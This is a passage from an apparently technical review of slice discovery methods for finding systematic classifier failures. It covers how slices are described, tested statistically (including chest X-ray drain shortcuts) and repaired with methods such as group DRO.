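The embedding can change the result as much as the clustering method does. When Plumb and colleagues replaced Domino's CLIP embeddings with the classifier's own activations, its discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 64% to 80%, and its false discovery rate fell from 7% to 2%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that CLIP embeddings worked better on photographs. CLIP learned from photographs and captions on the web, so it probably represents photographs better than the simple shapes in SpotCheck. This may also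 partly explain why Domino did worse than Spotlight on SpotCheck but better on COCO. Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings for their image tests, even with PlaneSpot, which was designed for the classifier's own activations.

The number of slices matters because precision-at-10 counts only the best slice. In the earlier example with a quarter of the images in the slice, returning 20 random groups instead of five would raise the average score from 0.41 to 0.52. Konforti and colleagues used the silhouette score to set the number of slices for Spotlight, as they had for Domino. Spotlight scored between 0 and 0.05 on Waterbirds, so this choice may have lowered its scores a lot.

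Tuning made a large difference too. On the 20 set-ups that Plumb and colleagues used for tuning, Spotlight discovered 88% of the planted slices when its minimum size was set to 2% of the data and 48% when it was set to 4%. A minimum of 1% also gave 88%, but the two best settings differed in which slices they found, depending on how specific the slices were. Barlow's discovery rate ranged from 7% to 48% as its decision tree grew deeper. Plumb and colleagues could pick the best settings only because they knew the planted slices.

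Planted failures may also differ from natural ones. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of planting them in 50 SpotCheck set-ups. When they mislabelled half of each slice instead of all of it, the network learned the intended failures in 36 set-ups, and with 30% mislabelled, in five. When they left the slice out of the training data, it learned them in none, because it still classified the missing images well. SpotCheck therefore tests failures that come from consistently wrong labels, where the classifier is wrong on nearly every member of the slice. The undrained lungs in the invented test set, with an error rate of 60%, would be harder to separate from their neighbours.

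Yu and colleagues also ran the methods on two full datasets without planting anything. One classifier predicted whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the other whether a chest X-ray came from an ill or a healthy patient. They searched each true class separately. The classifier's accuracy on the worst slice from each method was:

| True class | All images | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot | MCSD |
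|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 76% | 26% | 35% | 68% | 34% |
| Other hair | 98% | 66% | 82% | 94% | 76% |
| Ill | 46% | 20% | 32% | 43% | 32% |
| Healthy | 91% | 65% | 88% | 70% | 63% |

Spotlight found the slice with the lowest accuracy in three of the four classes, although it had done poorly in several tests with planted slices. Domino's slice of healthy patients was only about 3 percentage points below the average, less than the 10-point gap that Domino's own evaluation required for underperformance.

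Yu and colleagues had no ground-truth slices for measuring coherence, so they looked at sample images. All the samples from MCSD's slice of blond celebrities showed men, compared with just over half of Domino's. For the X-rays, MCSD's samples of ill patients were all frontal views, and its samples of healthy patients were all taken from the left side. The angle is easy to recognise, but the samples don't show whether it causes the errors or is only correlated with something else that does.

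## Can a found slice be described correctly in words?

A slice discovery method returns a list of examples, but a developer needs a description, such as "the classifier misses birds without sky behind them", to know which new photographs to collect and where not to use the classifier. Domino generates these descriptions automatically, while with Spotlight and PlaneSpot a person has to look at the images and write them.

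### Domino's automatic descriptions

Domino can describe slices because a cross-modal embedding places text in the same space as images. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe a slice in four steps:

1. Embed a large collection of candidate phrases.
2. Average the embeddings of the slice's members, giving more weight to the more probable members.
3. Subtract the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
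4. Return the phrase whose embedding *t* has the largest dot product with the result:

$$\arg\max_{t}\; t^{\top}\left(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}\right)$$

A two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction is needed. The first coordinate measures how much an image looks like a bird, and the second runs from forest (negative) to sky (positive). Most birds in the data are in front of the sky, so the average bird is at (0.9, 0.5). The classifier misses birds without sky, and the average of that slice is (0.9, −0.2). Subtracting the average bird from the slice average gives (0, −0.7).

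| Phrase | Text embedding | Dot product with the slice average | Dot product after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "bird in a forest" | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| "forest" | (0, −1) | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "sky" | (0, 1) | −0.20 | −0.70 |

Without the subtraction, Domino would return "bird", which the developer already knows. With it, the bird coordinate cancels and "forest" wins.

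The class average includes the slice itself. If the slice holds only one class and makes up a share *s* of it, subtracting the class average from the slice average gives (1 − *s*) times the gap between the slice and the rest of the class. This shrinks the scores but leaves the phrases in the same order. If the slice mixes classes, the highest-scoring phrase may describe a difference between the classes rather than what sets the slice apart. For example, if 60% of the slice's members are birds and 40% are not, subtracting the average bird leaves part of the difference between birds and other things.

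Slices defined by something missing are also hard to describe. In the example, the difference points away from "sky", so Domino needs a phrase for what is there instead. The phrase "bird without sky" may not help. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* cites evidence that CLIP treats a sentence much like an unordered bag of words, in which case "without sky" could be embedded close to "sky". The undrained lungs pose the same difficulty, because they are grouped by the absence of a tube. Users can partly address this by also reading the lowest-scoring phrases, which in the bird example would include "sky".

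The source of the phrases depends on the data. For celebrity faces, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote thirty templates with blanks, such as "a photo of a (blank) woman". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, produced 100,000 phrases from them, and the researchers kept the 10,000 it scored as most plausible. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For chest X-rays and EEG recordings, they used 159,830 and 41,258 doctors' reports, respectively. The text doesn't have to describe the images under study, but Domino can only return a phrase that is in the collection. Each ImageNet phrase adds only one word to the template, so Domino can't return "dog on a sofa" from that collection.

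Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a dictionary synonym, first or in the top ten. They did this only for photographs:

| Slice type | Right name first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

A random choice among 10,000 phrases would put the right one first about once in 10,000 times, so the method clearly picks up real information, but the right name is missing from the top ten in more than four out of ten cases. The rates cover the whole procedure, so some failures may come from a badly found slice rather than from the description step. A good paraphrase counts as a failure unless it is a listed synonym, which makes the test strict. But counting any top-ten appearance as a success is lenient, because a developer who sees ten phrases doesn't know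 which one is right.

For medical data, the evidence consists only of examples. In three EEG tests where the seizure classifier did badly on young patients, the top phrases came from reports that mention a young age.

Domino always returns a phrase, even for a slice with no common theme. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes two automatic descriptions from an earlier evaluation, "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". A fluent but wrong description is more dangerous than nonsense like this, which users can at least recognize. None of the four steps checks whether the classifier does badly on images that fit the phrase.

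### What people write when they look at a slice

The user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* did make that check, with people instead of a program writing the descriptions. The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures in it. They chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and looked for slices among the images containing each one, so every error was a missed object. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices per object, 40 in total. A baseline supplied another 20, each made up of randomly chosen errors.

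The 15 participants were students with some background in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each slice came from. For each slice, they saw the top 20 images, with the errors marked, and described one group on which they believed the network did badly. They also selected the images that fit their description and rated how hard it had been to write. Three participants described each slice, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

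To test a hypothesis such as "giraffes with zebras", the researchers had CLIP rank all the giraffe images by similarity to the description. They went through the 80 most similar and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which source the slice came from or which images the network had missed. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to "a photo of a giraffe". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points lower. The images came from the same test set as the slices, so a sample could include some of the images the hypothesis was based on.

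The researchers found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the 180 hypotheses and scored only those:

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Images matching the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| Correct if compared with all images of the object | 53% | 41% | 20% |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found a difference between the three sources. Tukey's test, which compares the sources in pairs, found a significant difference only between Domino and the random errors (p = 0.0007). The p-values for PlaneSpot were 0.38 against the random errors and 0.06 against Domino. Domino's lead over the random errors stayed significant for required gaps from 10 to 40 points. The evidence is probably a little weaker than these p-values suggest, because the tests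 treat the hypotheses as independent even though each participant wrote twelve.

The last row of the table shows that the share of hypotheses counted as correct depends heavily on which images are used for comparison. CLIP tends to rank clear, typical pictures highest. The network recognised 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all broccoli images. Under the study's main rule, a hypothesis about broccoli was correct if accuracy on the group it described was below 68%, so it could count as correct even if the network did better on that group than on broccoli in general. The researchers chose this rule because CLIP had also picked the images that matched each description, and these are probably easier than average too. Comparing them with all images of the object, as in the last row, is therefore too strict. Domino came first under both rules, and also under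 a third way of retrieving images, but the share of correct hypotheses is only known roughly.

### A good fit does not make a description correct

The study found no sign that descriptions matching more of a slice's images were more likely to be correct, meaning that the classifier does badly on everything that fits them. Earlier evaluations often assumed that a description matching most of the images was correct. Across the descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching images and correctness was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. With fewer than 90 descriptions, the data can't rule out a weak relationship (a correlation of up to about 0.27), but even that would make the number of matching images a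 poor guide to correctness.

The likely reason is that the algorithms look for errors. In the earlier example, the classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, but a slice could contain 20 of the images it gets wrong. All 20 fit the description "zebras with people", but it would be false to conclude that the classifier does badly on such images in general. Domino's gamma of 10 in this study makes such slices more likely.

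People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants described the same group for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. One was a PlaneSpot slice that they described as broccoli on pizza. For 12 slices, all three descriptions were different.

Some of this disagreement is less serious than it sounds. The two annotators who compared the descriptions were told to treat "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different groups. Participants also had to name a single group, so when a slice contains two, two people can give different answers and each be right about one of them. In a pilot without that rule, people often wrote two groups joined by "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. However, two descriptions were counted as the same if either annotator thought they were, which makes the disagreement look smaller.

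One person's description of a slice is one of several possible hypotheses, so a team can collect a few descriptions and test each. Several participants asked for something similar. They wanted to see more images than the top 20, and one wanted to retrieve other images that fit the description to see how good it was. Radiologists looking at X-rays might agree more often than students looking at photographs, but the study didn't test experts.

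### Does the description give the cause?

An accurate description of a slice may not explain the classifier's errors. Domino's phrase describes how the images differ from their class in CLIP's embedding, which the classifier never uses. Konforti and colleagues object that explanations from an outside model are therefore only indirectly related to the source of the error and may carry over that model's biases.

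Their method, CB-SLICE, takes its explanations from the concepts that a bottleneck model itself predicts. After forming the slices, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and watches how the image's slice membership changes. The score for concept *i* has the same form as the one that CB-SLICE uses to select concepts:

$$(1-\hat c_i)\,D\big(P_{(0)}\Vert P\big)+\hat c_i\,D\big(P_{(1)}\Vert P\big)$$

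where *ĉᵢ* is the predicted probability of the concept and *P* is the image's original distribution over the slices. *P*₍₀₎ and *P*₍₁₎ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present, and *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CB-SLICE averages the score over the slice's members, and the concepts with the highest averages become the slice's keywords.

Suppose an image has a 95% probability of belonging to slice A and a 5% probability of belonging to slice B. Marking the concept "medium size" as absent would change these probabilities to 10% and 90%, a divergence of 2.38, while marking it as present would change nothing. If the model gave the concept a probability of 70%, the score is 0.3 × 2.38 = 0.71. If the model gave it 99%, the score is 0.02, so confident mistakes again get little weight.

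Each keyword is labelled with whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct. Without these labels, a developer could not tell from a phrase like "the digit 2" which of two kinds of failure had happened. In one slice of digit pairs, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another, it recognised both digits of the pair (2, 2) but gave the sum as 5. The training data had only 25 such pairs, compared with 250 of most others, so the second part of the model, which predicts the sum, had seen too few examples.

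On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a slice of land birds in front of a lake that the model misclassified as water birds. The slice's keywords pointed to the bird's size, which the model had wrongly predicted as medium. In the data, about 94% of medium-sized birds are water birds, and a medium-sized bird by a lake is almost always a water bird. The background alone doesn't explain the errors, since the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly.

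This explanation is more specific than "lake", but it does not prove the cause. The score measures what puts an image in a slice, which is not always what makes the model choose the wrong class. For the land birds, Konforti and colleagues base their argument on how often size and background occur together with each class. A bottleneck model allows a direct test, which would be to correct the size and see whether the predicted class changes.

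Konforti and colleagues also compared the keywords with those of Domino and of Bias-to-Text, which writes captions for images and extracts keywords from them. For a slice of misclassified women among the celebrity photographs, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man". The researchers call these explanations incorrect and warn that they could mislead attempts to fix the model. But the model had mistaken these women for men. Domino subtracts the average embedding of women from that of the slice, so "man" may mean that CLIP's embedding also places the photographs closer to men. That wouldn't explain the errors, but it could fairly describe how the images differ from others in their class.

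The comparison consists of a handful of examples and reports no score. Domino was also limited to describing slices that CB-SLICE had found, using phrases built from CB-SLICE's list of concepts. The comparison shows that outside descriptions can be wrong, but not how often.

The main objection to Konforti and colleagues' approach is that it needs concept labels, and they accept that it may work less well when the labels are noisy or incomplete. If the list for chest X-rays leaves out drains, the method may attribute errors to a listed concept that tends to occur with drains, such as the patient lying down. The approach also doesn't remove outside models altogether, since CLIP's mistakes in labelling the cat and dog photographs could affect the explanation. Finally, the keywords explain the bottleneck model rather than the classifier that a hospital uses.

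### Starting from the words

The zebra example goes wrong because the method picks the group before describing it. Some newer methods reverse the order. They list attributes in words, find all the images with each attribute, and then measure the classifier's accuracy on those images. Each group then includes the images that the classifier got right, so the way the algorithm chose the group doesn't inflate its error rate.

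In HiBug2, Chen and colleagues have GPT propose the attributes. GPT compares pairs of images from the dataset, names what differs, and suggests features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the whole image, such as its lighting. GPT then gives every image one tag per attribute, which turns the images into a table. HiBug2 searches this table much as SliceLine does. It combines tags, drops any combination with fewer than ten images, and reports those on which accuracy is at least 20 points below overall accuracy. It also removes a combination if the classifier does better on it than on a simpler version, since the extra tag then has nothing to do with the errors.

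For a network that recognises five kinds of bear, HiBug2 returned 1,086 error slices, each described by three tags. One was white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the network confused with polar bears. The descriptions are readable, but 1,086 slices are too many to act on, and many must overlap. Some are probably chance findings. Chen and colleagues report that the network was 78% accurate before retraining, and at that accuracy about 5% of random groups of ten images would fall more than 20 points below the average.

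Wrong tags are another risk, especially in small slices. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average accuracy, which is true of large slices, but two wrong tags in a slice of ten images can shift it by 20 points. The errors may also not be random, since a dark or blurred photograph can confuse both GPT and the classifier. Even correct tags don't guarantee success. When Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2's search the true concept labels, it reached a precision-at-10 of only 0.20 to 0.60 on their known slices, though they had adapted it to search all classes together.

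HiBug2 can also suggest failures that don't appear in the validation data. In one version, GPT receives only the attributes and the task, not the classifier's results. The bear network's accuracy on the slices GPT suggested was 18.4% lower than its overall accuracy. Much of what makes an image hard to classify can apparently be predicted without looking at the classifier, so a plausible description is weak evidence about the errors peculiar to one network.

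Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use the classifier's behaviour to decide which attributes to consider. For each class, their method works as follows:

1. Map the classifier's own activations into a space shared by images and text.
2. Subtract the average of the misclassified images from the average of the correctly classified ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports.
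4. Ask a language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, which attributes the sentences suggest the classifier relies on.
5. Score every image for each attribute, divide the images into those with and without it, and compare the error rates.

The direction of LADDER's subtraction makes missing features easier to describe, because it looks for what the correct predictions have and the errors lack. Domino looks for a phrase that fits the errors, which is hard to find when they share only a missing feature. For collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays, the sentences LADDER retrieved mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed them as an attribute. The classifier's accuracy was about 98% on the images that LADDER sorted as having a tube and 31% on those without.

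The attribute is right, but the gap is probably too large. LADDER uses the classifier's activations to label X-rays as showing a tube or not. If the classifier recognises a collapsed lung mainly by the tube, the activations that cause it to miss a collapse may also cause LADDER to label the X-ray as having no tube. Some missed cases with a tube would then be counted in the group without tubes. Elsewhere in their paper, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy on collapsed lungs without tubes for the same kind of network with standard training, about twice LADDER's figure.

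Recorded data avoid this circularity. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the metadata of a set of mammograms, and it proposed age as an attribute. The ages were recorded, so the researchers could divide the patients by true age. They found an accuracy gap of 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, LADDER had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino and FACTS, most clearly on medical images. But it depends on text that mentions the relevant attribute. When they replaced the captions with descriptions written by an image-reading language model, the results were about as good on photographs but worse on chest X-rays than with real radiology reports. Radiologists mention a chest tube because it matters to the patient's care, but they are much less likely to mention the brightness of the image or the letter R at its edge, and a classifier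 can fail on those too. A mixture model can still put such X-rays in one component if the embedding captures the difference, but someone then has to notice what they share.

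## How is a suspected slice confirmed and what can be done about it?

Describing a slice as "collapsed lungs without a drain" implies that the classifier often errs on X-rays that fit the description, including those the search didn't return. The images in the slice can't confirm this, because the method selected them partly for being misclassified. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, a classifier with 90% accuracy on a group appears to have 0% accuracy if the method returns only the images it got wrong.

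The usual safeguard is to fit a model on one part of the data and measure accuracy on another. This fails if the rule that assigns new photographs to the slice uses the classifier's predictions, as Domino's does. Eyuboglu and colleagues could apply the slices to separate test data because they were comparing them with known slices, but the same procedure would not give a fair accuracy for a described group. Suppose the component of missed zebras gives the prediction "zebra" a probability of 0.1, and a neighbouring component gives it 0.9. At gamma 10, a correct prediction counts against the first component by 10 × ln 9 ≈ 22 nats, so a new photograph that the classifier gets right will rarely be assigned to it. Out of 200 new photographs of zebras with people, the rule may again select only the 20 errors, giving an accuracy of 0% instead of 90%.

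Using only the true label is safer but can still mislead. Suppose that 100 of the healthy lungs in the invented test set have a drain, and the classifier calls 80 of them collapsed. A rule that uses the true label can pick out these 100 X-rays, on which accuracy is 20%. But the description "X-rays with a drain" would also cover the 1,600 collapsed lungs with drains, of which the classifier gets 1,540 right. Accuracy on all 1,700 is 92%. The description therefore has to include the class, as in "healthy lungs with a drain".

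### A test that uses only the description

The confirming test should therefore choose its examples by the description alone. Plumb and colleagues suggest doing this for hypotheses that people write: for "zebras outside", one would measure the classifier on a new sample of zebras outside. A hospital could test the drain hypothesis as follows:

1. Write down the description, the comparison group and the smallest gap that matters.
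2. Collect X-rays of collapsed lungs from patients who played no part in the search.
3. Have a radiologist mark the drains without seeing the classifier's predictions.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy on the two groups.

Suppose the new sample gives these results:

| Collapsed lungs | X-rays | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a drain | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| With a drain | 320 | 304 | 95% |

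The gap is 50 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{80}+\frac{0.95\times0.05}{320}}\approx 0.057$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 39 to 61 points.

If the hospital tests 25 candidate descriptions on this sample, it needs a stricter standard, because with 25 independent tests at the 5% level and no real slices, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 25, so each interval must extend 3.09 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The interval for the drains becomes 32 to 68 points, still far above a 10-point margin.

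A weaker candidate would not be confirmed. Suppose 100 of the 400 X-rays come from the bedside, and the classifier catches 75 of these and 265 of the other 300. The gap is 13 points, with an ordinary interval of 4 to 23 and a corrected one of −1 to 28. The corrected interval includes zero, so the hospital can't rule out chance, and even the ordinary interval doesn't show that the gap exceeds 10 points.

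The correction for multiple testing depends on the number of descriptions the hospital tests on the new sample, not the number it screened on the old data. If it screens 25 on the old data and tests only three of them on the new sample, it can divide the significance threshold by three.

### Decoys for explanations found by chance

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for checking explanations of a language model's errors. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, it computes the difference in error rate between questions that have the property and questions that don't. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes-or-no values among the questions, which keeps the group sizes the same but removes any real connection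 with the errors.

With *L* real properties and *K* decoys, let *R* and *D* be the numbers whose gap reaches a given threshold. The estimated share of chance findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1,R)}$$

For example, if 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is (10/200) × 8/6 = 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It confirms a property only if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

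In a controlled test where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, it got 65% of the questions wrong when they required a long chain of lookups, and 7.5% otherwise. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of those six involved long chains, so they were one pattern. On samples from two public question-answering benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed none. SliceLine, the search method for tables, still returned a group from LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, one property had a gap of 36 points in the discovery set but only 5 in the holdout set, as would be expected if selection had exaggerated the gap.

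The decoys added little. Repantis and colleagues also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that sets each p-value's threshold by its rank. With 10 properties and a 10% target, the sixth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.06 for six findings to pass. This procedure confirmed the same six properties and none on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. The standard correction therefore seems better when the properties are fixed in advance.

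### Stronger matches and labelled examples

Images often fit a description only to some degree. *GH-ESD* uses the degree of fit to check hypotheses about object detectors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object matches the description, including objects the detector got right. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the model's preference for "yes" over "no". GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, moves a window along the list, and fits a line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line rises by more than 0.2 in error rate per unit of score.

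GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 on a benchmark of failures defined by experts, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Checking the trend instead of applying a fixed error-rate threshold improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3.7% on average. The benchmark is easier than real data because its designers replaced all predictions outside the experts' slices with correct ones, leaving no scattered errors that could be mistaken for a slice.

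The steepest-line rule is also vulnerable to chance. In a window of five objects with scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error on the highest-scoring object gives a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. A second version of GH-ESD requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error, with p below 0.05. It did about as well as the first (an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77) and held up under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so it seems preferable. Neither version suits a slice where the error rate is 60% at every score above 0.5, because the error rate doesn't rise with the score.

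Some slices are easier to recognise than to describe. In active slice discovery, an annotator judges whether selected examples belong to the slice, and these answers train a small classifier to recognise the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried this on toxic comments, using the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 as the classifier's inputs. The most effective strategies selected the comments on which the classifier was least certain. For a slice defined by the reaction "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels.

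That figure is the highest test accuracy across the configurations they tried, so selection probably inflates it somewhat. Accuracy can also overstate how well a method works when a slice is small. If 20% of comments belonged to the slice, always answering "no" would score 80%. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, while "disagree" and "sad" were harder, probably because their comments share fewer words. To confirm a slice this way, a team would still have to apply the learned rule to new comments, including those the toxicity classifier gets right.

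### A diagnosis from chest X-rays

*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used slice discovery to investigate an unexplained gap in how well X-ray classifiers perform on men and women. Earlier researchers had found that the classifiers did better on men for some diseases and on women for others, even when the training data contained equal numbers of men and women. One team had suspected that breast shadows caused the gap, but ruled them out.

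Olesen and colleagues trained networks to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from the NIH and CheXpert collections, using one X-ray per patient. They inserted a layer with 128 outputs into each network, trained only that layer, and fitted a Gaussian mixture to its outputs, separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. A collapsed lung with a predicted probability of 30% contributes (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to that mean.

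The best and worst clusters contained different shares of X-rays with drains, which suggested that the networks relied on the drains. The paper's text reports this difference in the opposite direction from what that explanation requires, probably by mistake. The predicted probabilities supported the explanation, as they were higher for patients with drains in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the lung had collapsed.

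Drains could explain the gap between the sexes only if men and women had them at different rates. In CheXpert, about half of both men and women with a collapsed lung had a drain, but among patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A network that treats drains as a sign of disease would therefore raise more false alarms for men. On test data with the natural distribution of drains, the AUC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When Olesen and colleagues made the share of patients with drains the same for both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

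This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, because the researchers changed the mix of test patients without changing the networks. It does not prove that the gap vanished. The ten resamplings all came from the same data, so they provide little evidence about patients elsewhere, and the clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases.

The same method suggested a new shortcut for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. The researchers looked at the images, suspected the cables of heart monitors, and labelled 100 X-rays from each of four clusters:

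| Patients | Cables in the worst cluster | Cables in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this pattern if the network used cables as a sign of disease. Only 400 labels were needed to see the pattern, but Olesen and colleagues did not run the balanced test for cables, so the cause remains a hypothesis. They also did not retrain any network.

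*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* automates part of such a diagnosis. It looks for words that are more common in the records of misclassified patients than in those of correctly classified patients of the same class. When the researchers made a classifier for collapsed lungs rely on medical devices, the method found words such as "tube" and "line". When they mislabelled frontal X-rays, it found "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal views, so the word was a clue to the right images but did not directly name the frontal view as their shared attribute. A hospital that took the word literally might have blamed the machine for the errors.

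### Matching the remedy to the cause

Equal numbers of men and women had not closed the gap because the imbalance that mattered was in the drains. In general, the remedy depends on which of the three common causes applies.

If a slice is rare, the developer can collect more examples of it, which takes far less work with a confirmed description of what to look for. In Waterbirds, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land, so collecting at random would take about 86 new images to get one more.

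If the cause is a misleading correlation, more data of the same kind will contain the same correlation. The developer has to break it, for example by making drains equally common among collapsed and healthy lungs. Discarding images to achieve this balance is wasteful. If the invented set of 10,000 X-rays were training data, cutting the other three combinations to the size of the smallest, the 100 healthy lungs with drains, would leave 400 images. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs a smaller balanced set because it keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer on that set.

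If the labels in the slice are wrong, someone has to correct them. Giving the slice more weight in training would make the network learn the wrong labels more thoroughly.

When no repair works, the hospital can restrict how it uses the classifier. It could choose not to rely on it for patients without drains, but those patients most need the diagnosis. A milder option is to set a separate decision threshold for each group. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a single threshold for all skin lesions would catch fewer cancers than intended among the lesions that are hard enough to diagnose that they need a biopsy.

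After any repair, the other slices also need to be checked again. Plumb and colleagues cite work in which fixing one failure often made others worse.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group counts for little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

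Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the loss, and *n_g* is the number of training examples in group *g*. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced an efficient way to do this. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × the group's loss), rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network in proportion to them. Suppose drained and undrained lungs start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With η = 0.1, the undrained lungs' weight rises to 0.525 after one step. It would reach 0.88 after twenty steps if the losses stayed the same, but it grows more slowly as the network improves on undrained lungs.

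Group DRO fails on large networks without strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has little left to improve in the worst one. On celebrity photographs, without strong regularisation, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on blond men in new data. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

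Sagawa and colleagues then tuned all the methods, and compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples every group equally often. The accuracy on the worst group was:

| Data | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Pairs of sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

In exchange, average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. All these results rely on group labels for every training example.

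### Repair with discovered groups

GEORGE was designed to avoid those labels by using its clusters as the groups for group DRO. In 2020, Sohoni and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on celebrity faces, but found no clear gain on skin lesions. The gains came even though the clusters were far from pure, and better clusters helped much more. Clustering BiT embeddings of the faces raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% reached with true group labels.

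*GH-ESD* provides a recent comparison of repairs that use discovered slices. For all methods except LADDER, the researchers retrained the last layer on images that matched the slices well and images that matched them poorly. For LADDER, they trained one classifier per slice and combined them. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Source of the slices | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
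| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| LADDER | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% |

The Waterbirds results are too close to rank because they vary by about 1 to 3 points between runs. The choice of slices clearly matters on the faces, where Domino's slices led to much better classifiers than GEORGE's original clusters. However, the repair method also changed, so the slices may not explain all of the improvement.

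The same researchers repaired a bicycle detector by giving extra weight to images with partly hidden bicycles. Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle images. These scores cover all bicycles, so they show that the repair helped overall but not how much detection of partly hidden bicycles improved.

Many repairs that seem to need no group labels still use them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison does so. *SAGE* (2026) lists results for Just Train Twice, which trains a network, gives extra weight to its errors and trains again. On celebrity faces, its worst-group accuracy is 81.1% with group labels in the validation data and 40.6% without them, about the same as ordinary training. Group labels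 are not always necessary, since DISC, another method listed in *SAGE*, reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds without any.

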